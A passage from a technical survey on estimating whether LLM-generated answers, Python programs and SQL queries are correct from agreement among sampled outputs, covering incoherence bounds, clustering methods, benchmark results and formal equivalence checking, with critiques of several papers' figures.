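When a wrong answer is the most probable one, taking more votes makes it more likely to win. If the correct answer has probability 0.35 and a single wrong answer has 0.65, one sample is right 35% of the time, but the majority of nine is right only 17% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves in general that voting amplifies whichever answer is most probable. In its experiments, on 6.6% of problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once, but a wrong answer appeared more often and won the vote.

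Disagreement can still be a good estimate of error in practice. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) trained a neural network twice with different random seeds. The two copies could have disagreed at any rate from zero to twice the error rate, but the measured disagreement rate was very close to the error rate.

Calibration would make average error equal average disagreement. Suppose that, across many prompts, a class with probability $p_c$ is the correct one with probability $p_c$. A sample is then right with average probability $\sum_c p_c \times p_c$, which is also the probability that two samples agree. Checking whether a given model is calibrated in this way requires labelled examples.

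### When the check makes mistakes

A system measures disagreement with an equivalence check, whose two kinds of mistake affect the bound differently. False merges treat different outputs as equivalent, so the measured disagreement $D$ is at most the true incoherence $I$. The bound $D \le 2E$ therefore still holds, though it guarantees less. Testing programs on a limited set of inputs can miss differences, but it keeps the bound valid.

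False splits create disagreement where there is none. Let $s$ be the probability that a random pair of samples is equivalent but the check treats it as different. Then

$$D \le I + s \le 2E + s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \ge \frac{D-s}{2}$$

With $D = 0.54$ and $s = 0.1$, the lower bound on error falls from 0.27 to 0.22. If $s$ is as large as $D$, the bound falls to zero. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" but chooses evenly among three wordings. Under a character-by-character check, two of its answers will differ two-thirds of the time. Without the correction for $s$, the inequality would imply an error of at least one-third, although the model's actual error is zero.

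If the judge is fallible, someone has to measure $s$ by labelling a random sample of the pairs that the judge separated. The inequality also holds for averages over many prompts, so this measurement supports a bound on the model's average error, but not on its error for any single prompt, where the judge may be much worse than usual.

We can avoid the correction by applying the same exact comparison to the reference answer. Character-by-character comparison is transitive, so the proof still holds, but "It's Canberra" then counts as an error when the reference is "Canberra". Programs that add decimals in a different order from the reference also count as errors. The bound therefore applies to an error rate that includes harmless differences, which is rarely the rate people want to measure.

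### How many trials are enough?

In one trial, a system samples two new programs and one new input, and records whether the outputs differ. The fraction of differing trials estimates the incoherence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, states that $N$ trials miss the true value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives the number of trials that Valentin and colleagues state in their first guarantee:

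$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is 738 trials. If 30% of them show a difference, then with 95% confidence the incoherence is at least 0.25 and the error is at least 0.125.

Their second guarantee needs far fewer trials because it only asks whether any disagreement appears. If the incoherence is above $\varepsilon$, the chance that all $N$ trials agree is below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To make this at most $\delta$, we need

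$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the ratio is 58.4, so 59 agreeing trials, which take 118 programs, are enough to bound the incoherence by 0.05 with 95% confidence. This means that a task whose incoherence is above 0.05 has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials. The 95% is not the probability that a task that passed has low incoherence, which also depends on how common incoherent tasks are.

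Both formulas are correct, but Valentin and colleagues go too far when they present the second as a way to "certify that Coder generates correct programs", where Coder is the model. A model that writes the same wrong program every time passes all 59 trials. Conversely, one observed difference proves that the error is above zero but not how large it is.

The guarantees also require new programs in every trial, which takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, Valentin and colleagues instead sample ten programs once and draw every pair from those ten. A thousand trials then measure disagreement among those ten programs precisely, but give much less information about the model. Suppose 5% of a model's programs share a bug that changes every output, and the rest agree. The incoherence is 0.095, and 59 trials with new programs each time would miss it 0.3% of the time. A sample of ten programs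 would include no buggy ones 60% of the time, and then no number of inputs could reveal a difference.

Drawing pairs from ten programs lowers the estimate by 10% on average, because a tenth of the draws pair a program with itself. In the 6-3-1 example, 27 of the 45 pairs of distinct samples differ, a rate of 0.6, while the calculation from shares gave 0.54. An error in this direction is safe when the estimate is used as a lower bound.

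### Accepting a large class

A different guarantee applies to systems that return an answer only when enough samples fall in one class. Ravuri and Amarasinghe bound the probability of accepting a class whose true probability $C$ is below the threshold $\tau$. Let $K$ be the number of the $n$ samples that land in the class. For any $\lambda > 0$, $K$ reaches $n\tau$ exactly when $e^{\lambda K}$ reaches $e^{\lambda n \tau}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a value $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$, so

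$$P(K \ge n\tau) \le e^{-\lambda n\tau}\left(1-C+Ce^{\lambda}\right)^n$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^\lambda = \tau(1-C)/(C(1-\tau))$. Substituting this value gives

$$P(K \ge n\tau) \le e^{-nD(\tau\|C)}, \qquad D(\tau\|C) = \tau\ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}$$

where $D(\tau\|C)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

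Ravuri and Amarasinghe illustrate the bound with 100 samples and a gap of 0.2 between $\tau$ and $C$. They put the divergence at about 0.14 and the bound at about one in a million. These figures are correct near the ends of the scale, for instance with a threshold of 0.95 and a true share of 0.75. For a threshold of 0.6 and a true share of 0.4, the divergence is 0.08 and the bound is 0.0003, which is still small, and the exact probability is 0.00004. With ten samples, a class with a true share of 0.4 reaches the 0.6 threshold about 17% of the time.

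The formula applies to a class fixed in advance, but the system uses the samples to pick the largest class. If two classes each have probability 0.5, each gets at least 60 of 100 samples 2.8% of the time, so one or the other does 5.7% of the time. Splitting the samples in half, as described earlier for the largest-class share, removes this problem.

The bound applies to the size of the class, and a large class can be wrong. Ravuri and Amarasinghe's argument for correctness depends on a separate assumption, that correct programs fall into one class while incorrect ones are spread across many. *CITE* (2026) offers a procedure for certifying that an answer is the most probable one under the model, even if the user decides when to stop sampling by looking at the results. It describes this guarantee as "distinct from semantic correctness of the answer".

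Mistakes in the equivalence check affect this bound in the opposite way from the incoherence bound. False splits only make the system abstain more often than necessary, but false merges break the guarantee. If two classes each have a probability of 0.35 and the tests fail to separate them, the measured share of the merged class approaches 0.7 as the number of samples grows. Ravuri and Amarasinghe write that the guarantees from more samples and from more tests "compound multiplicatively", but extra samples cannot reveal a difference that the tests miss. It is therefore safe to conclude from tests on a finite set of inputs that a model is sometimes wrong, but riskier to conclude that most of its programs do the same thing.

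### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

Valentin and colleagues tested how much error can be detected from disagreement. They ran 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short Python tasks: 426 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs at temperature 0.6 and generated 1,000 inputs by mutating the benchmark's test inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or deleting a character. They didn't let a model write the starting inputs, because its code might do better on inputs it had written. They used a reference program's outputs as the correct answers when measuring error, but didn't use them to measure incoherence.

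Averaged across models, some disagreement appeared on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had errors. The abstract describes this as identifying two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the figures are percentages of tasks. A task counts as detected if any trial shows a difference, even when most of the programs are right.

Tasks without disagreement still had a mean error of 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% for all tasks. Most of this error must come from inputs on which nearly all ten programs gave the same output and the reference program gave a different one. Some of these differences may not be real mistakes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs can be wrong. A mutated input may also be one the description doesn't cover.

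Disagreement proved only a small part of the error. Average incoherence was 12% on MBPP and 5.6% on HumanEval, which guarantees errors of at least 6% and 2.8%, but the measured errors were 30% and 10.5%. Disagreement is therefore mainly a warning sign here, and its usefulness depends on the measured detection rates.

Those rates varied widely between models. The extended version of the paper, *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), gives results for each model, and the table shows four from HumanEval.

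| Model | Mean error | Incoherence | Tasks with errors detected | Mean error where no disagreement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% | 2.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B made over three times as many errors as Claude 4 Sonnet, but when all of a model's programs agreed, Llama's were more likely to be correct. Sonnet repeated most of its mistakes across samples, so agreement was weak evidence that it was right. DeepSeek R1 had a low error rate without this problem, but a detection rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another. All 16 models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

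Valentin and colleagues also varied the settings for GPT-4o one at a time. They detected 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors when they sampled two programs per task, 64% with five, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost of sampling rose from $1.76 to $44. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Part of that gain may be less useful than it looks, because a higher temperature can also introduce rare, easily detected mistakes that the model would not otherwise have made.

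Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 per task helped much less, adding about six percentage points on each benchmark. So on these short tasks, missed differences between programs explain few of the undetected errors.

Incoherence worked much better for comparing models than for judging single tasks. Within a model, the rank correlation between incoherence and error across tasks averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. When Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement, the ranking correlated at 0.92 and 0.94 with the one based on reference programs. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace reference programs in evaluating models.

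That conclusion is safer when all models run with the same settings than when developers choose their own. At temperature zero, any model would show no disagreement and rank first. Even at equal temperatures, a consistent model can look better than it is. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick had lower average incoherence than DeepSeek R1 (6.8% against 8.1%) but higher error (29.8% against 22.9%).

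## How well does shared behaviour predict correct code?

If two programs behave differently, at least one is wrong, but a developer usually wants evidence that a program is safe to use. Agreement between samples cannot prove this, so only experiments can show how strong that evidence is. Several research groups have sampled programs, compared their behaviour, and measured how well the result predicts whether the code passes a benchmark's tests. Their methods differ mainly in how they decide that two programs behave alike.

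### Symbolic clustering

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted semantic entropy to code by replacing the NLI model with symbolic execution. A symbolic executor runs a program on symbols, so at a branch such as `if age > 60` it can follow both sides and record the condition that leads to each. The trace of a path consists of these conditions and a formula for every variable along the way. Sharma and David define two programs as equivalent when their traces match for every condition. Loops can create endless paths, so the comparison stops at a fixed depth.

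Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that matching traces separates a loop from an equivalent recursion. Their objection applies to this definition but much less to the experiment, in which Sharma and David gave each pair of programs to CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, for at most ten seconds. They put the two programs in one class unless the tool found an input on which the programs behaved differently. The main risk is that CrossHair runs out of time before finding a difference, so two programs that behave differently end up in one class. The algorithm also joins classes that share a member, which makes such an error more damaging.

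The method then has to decide how much each program counts. The programs were around 200 tokens long, and multiplying that many token probabilities can give a number so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Sharma and David tried two remedies, which were to correct the probabilities for length or to ignore them and give each of the $n$ programs a weight of $1/n$. Adding up the weights in a class gives its probability $p(c \mid x)$, and the standard entropy is

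$$H = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The paper prints this formula without the factor $p(c \mid x)$ in front of the logarithm. In its worked example, three wrong programs fall into three classes with probabilities 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The printed formula gives 7.4 (with base-10 logarithms), which Sharma and David read as high uncertainty. The standard formula gives 0.005 nats, or near-complete certainty, because one wrong program holds almost all the weight. If the three programs are weighted equally, the entropy is $\ln 3$ (about 1.10 nats), the maximum for three programs. The example is therefore a good argument for counting samples and ignoring token probabilities.

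The paper has several versions, and these figures are from one that samples five programs per problem from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the weaker codegen-6B-mono. The benchmark is LiveCodeBench, which then had 831 programming-contest problems. On the easy problems, the correlation between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's uncertainty and the share of tests its top program passed was −0.56 with length-corrected weights and −0.51 with equal weights, compared with −0.04 for the original NLI-based method. For codegen-6B-mono, the two weightings gave −0.24 and −0.31. This version's abstract calls the correlation strong, while another version's omits "strong". The milder wording fits better, since a correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in correctness.

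Sharma and David report a false positive rate of 0.02% when the system abstains by rejecting programs with high uncertainty. A false positive is a program that the system accepts although it fails too many tests. The figure cannot be right, because a single false positive among 831 problems would be 0.12%. The results table lists 0.01% for both kinds of weights, next to accuracies of 81.2% and 77.8% and false negative rates of 17.5% and 20.3%. If accuracy, false negatives and false positives add up to 100%, the false positive rates are 1.3% and 1.9%. The paper most likely prints the fractions 0.01 and 0.02 as percentages.

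Even the corrected rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. Before choosing the threshold, Sharma and David discarded some of the wrong programs to balance the data. Keeping them all would have given the system more chances to accept a wrong one.

### Functional clustering

Functional clustering, described earlier, groups programs by their output vectors and returns a program only when the largest group holds a large enough share of the samples. In their main experiment, Ravuri and Amarasinghe pooled 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each of 212 LiveCodeBench tasks. A random program from the pool was wrong about 65% of the time. With a threshold that allowed errors in 2% of the returned answers, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 15.6%.

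Part of this drop came from voting alone. With no abstention threshold, returning a program from the largest class was correct on 50.9% of tasks, which cut the error rate from 65% to 49%. The rest came from abstaining on the tasks where the samples disagreed most.

The result with no errors is based on 33 answers. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, a sample this small with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 8.7%, at 95% confidence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the threshold using the same tasks on which they report results, which makes the result look better than it would on new tasks.

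A fairer test is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and apply it to another, as He, Sharma and David (2026) did in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They sampled ten programs per LiveCodeBench problem from GPT-4o-mini and aimed to accept at most 5% of the wrong programs. On the held-out problems, the system accepted 6.4% of the wrong programs, and 74.5% of its decisions to accept or reject were right. GPT-4o-mini solves 49% of the problems, so the system answered about 30% of them, and about 11% of its answers were wrong. The two experiments use different models and sample sizes, but the gap between 2% and 11% is a reason not to expect 2% in practice.

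*Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) proposes a system that sometimes abstains, which is meant to guarantee a limit on the share of returned programs that are wrong. The system judges correctness with automatically generated unit tests, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than those tests.

The share of samples in the largest class, which Ravuri and Amarasinghe call "an *exact* confidence estimate", is exact only in its comparison of recorded outputs. With 100 samples, a share near one-half has a standard error of five percentage points. The score also tends to overstate how much the samples agree, because programs in the same class may behave differently on inputs missing from the tests, all of which GPT-4o wrote.

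Pooling two models probably made the score more reliable. The system made no errors when the largest class held more than 57% of the programs. Each model supplied only half the pool, so a class of that size must contain programs from both. Two models are less likely to share a mistake than two samples from one model. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that pooling models strengthened the correlation with correctness under nearly every way of grouping programs it tested. Grouping by outputs gave the strongest correlation.

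The largest class was wrong on about 104 of the 212 tasks. In about half of these, the programs used a valid approach but exceeded the benchmark's time limit, which comparing outputs is not designed to detect. The model chose the wrong algorithm on 17 other tasks and overlooked a constraint in the problem on 14. Without those 31 tasks, the system could have answered 78 of the remaining 181 with no errors, compared with 33 of 212 when they are included. Avoiding errors on a few tasks with large wrong classes therefore requires a high threshold on every task, including those where a smaller majority is right.

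Ravuri and Amarasinghe separately tested newer models from the GPT-4.1 family. They set each model's threshold so that the system solved as many tasks as the model normally would with one attempt. GPT-4o then gave wrong answers on 4.1% of tasks and GPT-4.1 on 9.5%, and they call GPT-4o "the clear winner". But GPT-4.1 also solved 66.5% of tasks, compared with 36.9% for GPT-4o. As a share of the answers given, 10% of GPT-4o's were wrong and 12.5% of GPT-4.1's, a much smaller gap.

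### Counting partial agreement

Functional clustering puts two programs in different classes whether they differ on one test input or on all of them. Two methods from 2026 instead measure how much programs differ.

*Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) samples 100 programs and runs them on up to 20 inputs. Half of the inputs are boundary values such as zero, −1 and the empty list, and a language model writes the other half. The similarity $W_{ij}$ between programs $i$ and $j$ is the fraction of inputs on which they do the same thing. Two crashes count as the same if the error type matches, but two timeouts never do.

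These similarities form a table with one row and one column per program. Dividing every entry by the number of programs $N$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$ are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. Here, a large one indicates a large group of similar programs.) The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics, divided by its largest possible value:

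$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

This generalises semantic entropy. If every pair of programs agrees on all inputs or on none, the table has one block of ones per class. A block of $n_c$ programs has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $n_c$, which becomes $n_c/N$ after division by $N$. The sum is then the ordinary entropy over classes. For classes of 6, 3 and 1, it is again 0.90 nats before division by $\ln N$.

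The two methods give different results when classes partly agree. If ten programs split 8 to 2 between two classes, the ordinary entropy is 0.50 nats, however similar the classes are. The von Neumann entropy is also 0.50 nats if the classes agree on no inputs, but it falls to 0.14 nats if they agree on 90% of inputs, because the eigenvalues are then about 0.97 and 0.03.

The scores that He and colleagues propose use distance more directly. They first sort programs into classes by their outputs and then measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between two classes, which is the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ. Crashes count for a little less than a full difference if both programs crash. With $p_i$ as the share of samples in class $i$, the first score is

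$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

The second score, DSDE, compares every class only with the class $c^*$ of the program that the user would receive:

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\,d_{c^*,i}$$

Two LiveCodeBench problems illustrate the difference. In each, the ten programs split 8–2 into two classes. The first problem asks for a sum after replacing every digit of each number with that number's largest digit. Two programs crash on negative numbers, so the classes differ on one input in ten and the distance is 0.1. SDE is 0.016, and the returned program is correct. The second problem simulates pouring water between a glass and a mug. The classes differ on every input, so the distance is 1. SDE is 0.16, and all ten programs are wrong.

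The first problem shows why a yes-or-no partition can be too strict. The eight programs that pass the benchmark turn −5 into 55, which is no more sensible than crashing. The split comes from a strange input that the automatic generator produced and has little to do with whether the model's programs do the intended task. A partition gets finer with every test input, so one such input can separate equally good programs, while a distance gives that input only a small weight.

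Counting the samples that behave like the returned program also separates the two cases, although He and colleagues present the pair as evidence that only the distance between classes can. Eight of the ten samples behave like the returned program in the first problem, but only two do in the second, where it belongs to the smaller class.

### How much does partial credit add?

Code-MUE has an average AUROC of 0.78 over eight models and four benchmarks, compared with 0.57 for an entropy based on word overlap between programs. Most of this gain may come from simply running the programs. None of the baselines groups programs by their outputs, so the comparison cannot show how much Code-MUE's graph of partial similarities improves on such a grouping.

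Ren and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passes the tests. Their AUROC therefore measures how well the score identifies tasks that the model can solve at all, rather than whether the program a user receives is correct. A task with one correct program and 99 wrong ones counts as solved, although almost any program the user received would fail.

The paper's most impressive results are rank correlations between uncertainty and correctness, which reach −0.987 for GPT-4.1-mini on the HumanEval tasks. The paper describes the correctness measure as a pass-or-fail label for the returned program, but such strong correlations make more sense if it is the share of the 100 sampled programs that pass. Uncertainty and correctness would then partly measure the same thing, because when 95 of 100 programs are correct and behave alike, the pass rate is 0.95 and the entropy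 has to be low. That would make a correlation close to −1 much less surprising, and it wouldn't show that the score can detect a wrong answer on which the samples agree.

A better comparison appears in a table that He and colleagues use to study time limits. It includes a score labelled SE, apparently the ordinary entropy over the same output-based classes. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, with ten programs and ten inputs per problem, the results are:

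| Score | AUROC for the returned program | Correlation with the share of tests it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over classes (SE) | 0.824 | −0.543 |
| SDE | 0.826 | −0.589 |
| DSDE | 0.844 | −0.624 |

Distance barely changes the AUROC. Measuring it from the returned program adds about 0.02, but simply counting the samples that behave differently from that program might give part of the same gain. Distance helps more in predicting the share of tests passed, which makes sense because both reflect partial success. If a single failed test makes a program unusable, using the ordinary partition instead of distance loses very little here.

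These figures need some caution because one set of results may appear in the table twice. For one of the baselines, the AUROCs of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo are identical to three decimals at every level of difficulty, although GPT-4o-mini solves 49% of the problems and GPT-3.5-Turbo solves 31%.

SDE is also less new than it looks. If no program crashes, $2 \times \text{SDE}$ is the incoherence of the sampled programs on the test inputs, so SDE is the lower bound on error from the incoherence inequality. Yet He and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83 for SDE and only 0.53 to 0.69 for the incoherence method. Since the formulas agree when nothing crashes, this gap is not good evidence that using distance helps. It probably comes from differences in the inputs, the implementation or the treatment of crashes, which occurred in at least a fifth of all runs in their experiment.

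### Adding evidence from outside the partition

Distances, like classes, cannot reveal a mistake that all samples share, so a system has to find such errors by other means. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Is More Than Text*, combine three signals, none of which sorts programs into classes:

- The lexical signal averages the entropy of the five most uncertain tokens in a single program, since one wrong operator can break the code.
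- The algorithmic signal asks the model for ten plans in plain language and measures how much their steps overlap in wording.
- The functional signal asks the model for ten test cases, including expected outputs, and measures how many of them the program fails.

The combined score is a weighted average of the signals' ranks, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The experiment covers five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four benchmarks of Python problems. The combined score has an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the strongest baseline adapted from natural-language methods.

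The baselines include symbolic clustering but not functional clustering, so the gain of eight points doesn't show whether the three signals beat grouping programs by their outputs. On Qwen3-14B, the strongest multi-sample baseline compared the text of the programs and had an AUROC of 0.728, so symbolic clustering did no better than text similarity there. The lexical signal matched that baseline with a single program and less than a third of the computation.

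The three signals correlate only weakly (coefficients between 0.10 and 0.22), which helps explain why combining them works. The functional signal is especially useful because it compares a program's output with a prediction of the right output. A model might write a faulty sorting program every time and still correctly predict that 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3. Testing the programs against that prediction would expose the error they all share. The signal fails if the programs and the predictions reflect the same misreading of the task. It can also reject a correct program because the predicted output is wrong, which cannot happen when a system only compares the programs' outputs with each other.

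### Newer models and larger programs

Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in these experiments. The most recent one tested, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 82.7% of the LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt in He and colleagues' study. DSDE had an AUROC of 0.825 for this model across all difficulty levels, about the same as for the weaker models.

On the easy problems, however, the AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than chance. Opus failed fewer than 5% of them, so the figure depends on a small number of tasks and could easily change with a different set of problems. Even so, a score may become less useful as models improve. If better models mostly eliminate erratic errors, the errors that remain will be those on which their samples agree.

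How well shared behaviour predicts correct code also depends on the test inputs. In their main experiments, He and colleagues modified the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user would not have. When they instead generated inputs from the types of a function's parameters, the AUROC of DSDE for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The lower figure is still well above chance and is probably closer to what a user could expect.

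Most of the evidence comes from short, self-contained programs, which take little compute to run. Ren and colleagues measured 52 seconds per task to generate 100 programs, but less than a tenth of a second to run them on 20 inputs. But a function in a large project may need a database, a network connection or objects that other parts of the code create. It may also change files, so one run affects the next.

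He and colleagues applied their method to BigCodeBench, which they describe as "repository-scale", although most of its tasks require a single function that uses many software libraries. Many of these tasks accept several outputs, so He and colleagues grouped programs by which of the specification's conditions they satisfied. DSDE's AUROC was 0.668, much lower than on LiveCodeBench. This version also needs more information, because checking conditions from the specification partly tests correctness.

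Ren and colleagues suggest dividing large programs into functions and comparing each function separately. As an example, they had GPT-4.1-nano write one class from the Python library Requests 20 times. For one of the class's methods, 18 of the 20 versions were correct, and the uncertainty was low, at 0.09. This one result shows little about how well the score finds errors, because the model nearly always got the method right. Testing functions separately can also miss mistakes in how they work together, for example when one function returns a time in seconds and another takes it in milliseconds.

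When running the code is impractical, a language model can judge whether two programs do the same thing, as in *Functional Entropy* (2026). This needs no working environment, but the model may treat different programs as equivalent or equivalent programs as different.

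## What do matching SQL results show?

A database query is easier to run than most programs, because the data it needs is already there and reading it does not change it. A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into an SQL query and returns the table the query produces. To estimate its confidence, the system can sample several queries for one question, run them all on the same database, and compute the share that return the same table. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) call this score execution-based consistency in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*.

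Most experiments use two benchmarks, Spider and the harder BIRD, which supply databases, questions and a human-written reference query for each question. A generated query usually counts as correct if it returns the same table as the reference query on the one database supplied for that question. Because this is only one test input, two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence.

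### Three ways to match

Suppose a shop has a table called Orders with one row per order and columns for the order number, customer and year. The table comes from *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). A user asks how many customers placed an order in 2023, and a model samples ten queries. Four use `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows. Two use `COUNT(order_id)`, which also counts rows as long as every order has a number. The other four use `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`, which counts each customer once and is the only correct choice.

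If three customers placed one order each, all ten queries return 3. As soon as one of them orders again, six queries return 4 and four still return 3. The score therefore depends on which relation the system uses to group the queries:

| Two queries match if they have | Classes | Largest-class share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same text | 4, 4, 2 | 0.4 | 1.05 nats |
| the same result on every valid database | 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 nats |
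| the same result on this database | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A valid database obeys the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and rules such as "every order has a number". Changing the rules can change the second row of the table. If the shop allowed only one order per customer and required a customer on every order, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` would agree on every valid database, and all ten queries would form one class.

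Identical queries give the same result on every database, and queries that agree on every valid database also agree on this one. Each row of the table after the first therefore keeps the classes from the row above or merges some of them. The middle row uses the exact relation, so it makes no false splits or false merges, but its largest class here still contains a wrong answer.

Coincidences like this occur in the benchmarks too. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries return identical results on the supplied databases. They then ran the queries on a test suite with several databases per schema, which other researchers had selected to expose differences between queries. Only three pairs (0.44%) still matched.

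### Empty tables

A wrong filter often returns no rows, so queries with different wrong filters can produce the same empty table. Suppose a user asks for customers in the United Kingdom, and the database stores the country as "GB". One query filters for "UK", another for "Britain" and a third for "United Kingdom". All three return nothing, so their results agree perfectly even though every query is wrong. Comparing the text of the queries would distinguish them, and so would running them on a database that contains all three spellings.

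Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested whether an empty result is a useful warning that an answer is wrong. On two runs of BIRD, answers with an empty result were right only 6.5% and 3.2% of the time. Before running Spider, they predicted that such answers would be at least 30 percentage points less accurate than average. The gap was 19.6 points, and 73.0% of the 37 empty results were correct, perhaps because the right answer to some Spider questions is an empty table. Checking for empty results also misses many wrong filters in counting questions, because a count over no rows returns a row containing 0.

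### Order, duplicates and nulls

Even on one database, whether two results count as the same table depends on the comparison rule. BIRD's official rule compares them as sets of rows, so it ignores row order and repeated rows. This rule accepts the top five products in any order, even if the question asks for a ranking. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) therefore compares rows in order for such questions. For questions like "list any two papers", it accepts any two rows from the full correct list.

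Liu and colleagues compare row order only when the reference query sorts its results. A deployed system has no reference query, so it has to infer from the question whether order matters. In *ParSEval*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets developers see how disagreements change when they count duplicates or enforce links between tables.

SQL uses NULL for a missing value. `COUNT(*)` counts an order with no recorded customer, but `COUNT(customer_id)` skips it. Joins can also create nulls. In a query that recommends pages a user's friends like, an inner join returns nothing for a user without friends, while a left join can return rows filled with nulls.

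Venkat and Anjali use a looser rule that allows extra columns, so a list of names matches a table of names and cities. Matching under this rule is not transitive, because the table also matches a list of cities, but the two lists do not match each other. This barely affected their experiment, since a different way of forming classes changed the grouping for at most 16 answers per run and the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

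### How VeriEQL searches for a difference

VeriEQL, the bounded checker for SQL developed by He and colleagues, searches all valid databases within a limit on the number of rows per table. It translates the search into a logical formula rather than listing the databases one by one, and passes the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

Each table starts as a few rows whose values are unknowns. Each row also has a marker for whether it is deleted, so the same rows can represent smaller tables. VeriEQL then works through each query one operation at a time. A filter marks a row as deleted when the condition fails, and a join forms every pair of rows and marks the pairs that do not fit together. The complete formula is

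$$\Phi = \Phi_C \land \Phi_{Q_1} \land \Phi_{Q_2} \land \neg\Phi_{=}$$

where $\Phi_C$ contains the schema's rules, $\Phi_{Q_1}$ and $\Phi_{Q_2}$ describe the two results, and $\Phi_{=}$ states that the results are the same. If the solver finds values that make $\Phi$ true, they describe a valid database on which the queries differ. If it proves that no such values exist, the queries agree on every valid database up to the limit.

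In the Orders example with a limit of two rows, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be 1 for a row that exists and is from 2023, and 0 otherwise. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the customers. `COUNT(*)` returns $e_1 + e_2$, while `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` returns

$$e_1 + e_2 - e_1 e_2\,[c_1 = c_2]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the customers are the same and 0 if they are not. The results differ exactly when both rows exist and have the same customer, so the solver might return two orders by customer 7. With a limit of one row it finds no difference. It also finds none if the schema allows only one order per customer, because $\Phi_C$ then requires $c_1 \neq c_2$.

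To compare longer results with duplicates, $\Phi_{=}$ requires that both results have the same total number of rows and that each row in the first result appears the same number of times in the second. The second result therefore can't contain any other rows. VeriEQL can also compare rows in order.

In tests by He and colleagues on 24,455 pairs of queries, VeriEQL either proved bounded equivalence or found a difference for 77%. The original version treated a date as a single whole number, which is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year. SpotIt, the extension by Klopfenstein and colleagues, represents the year, month and day separately and adds operations on text. For CSC-32B, the system with the highest official BIRD score in their comparison, these changes raised the share of query pairs that the tool could encode from 84.8% to 94.9%.

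Klopfenstein and colleagues also rerun both queries in a real database system whenever the solver reports a difference, because the formula only approximates some SQL operations. Between 93% and 96% of the reported differences were real, so a system that skipped this step would treat some equivalent queries as different.

### What formal checking changed

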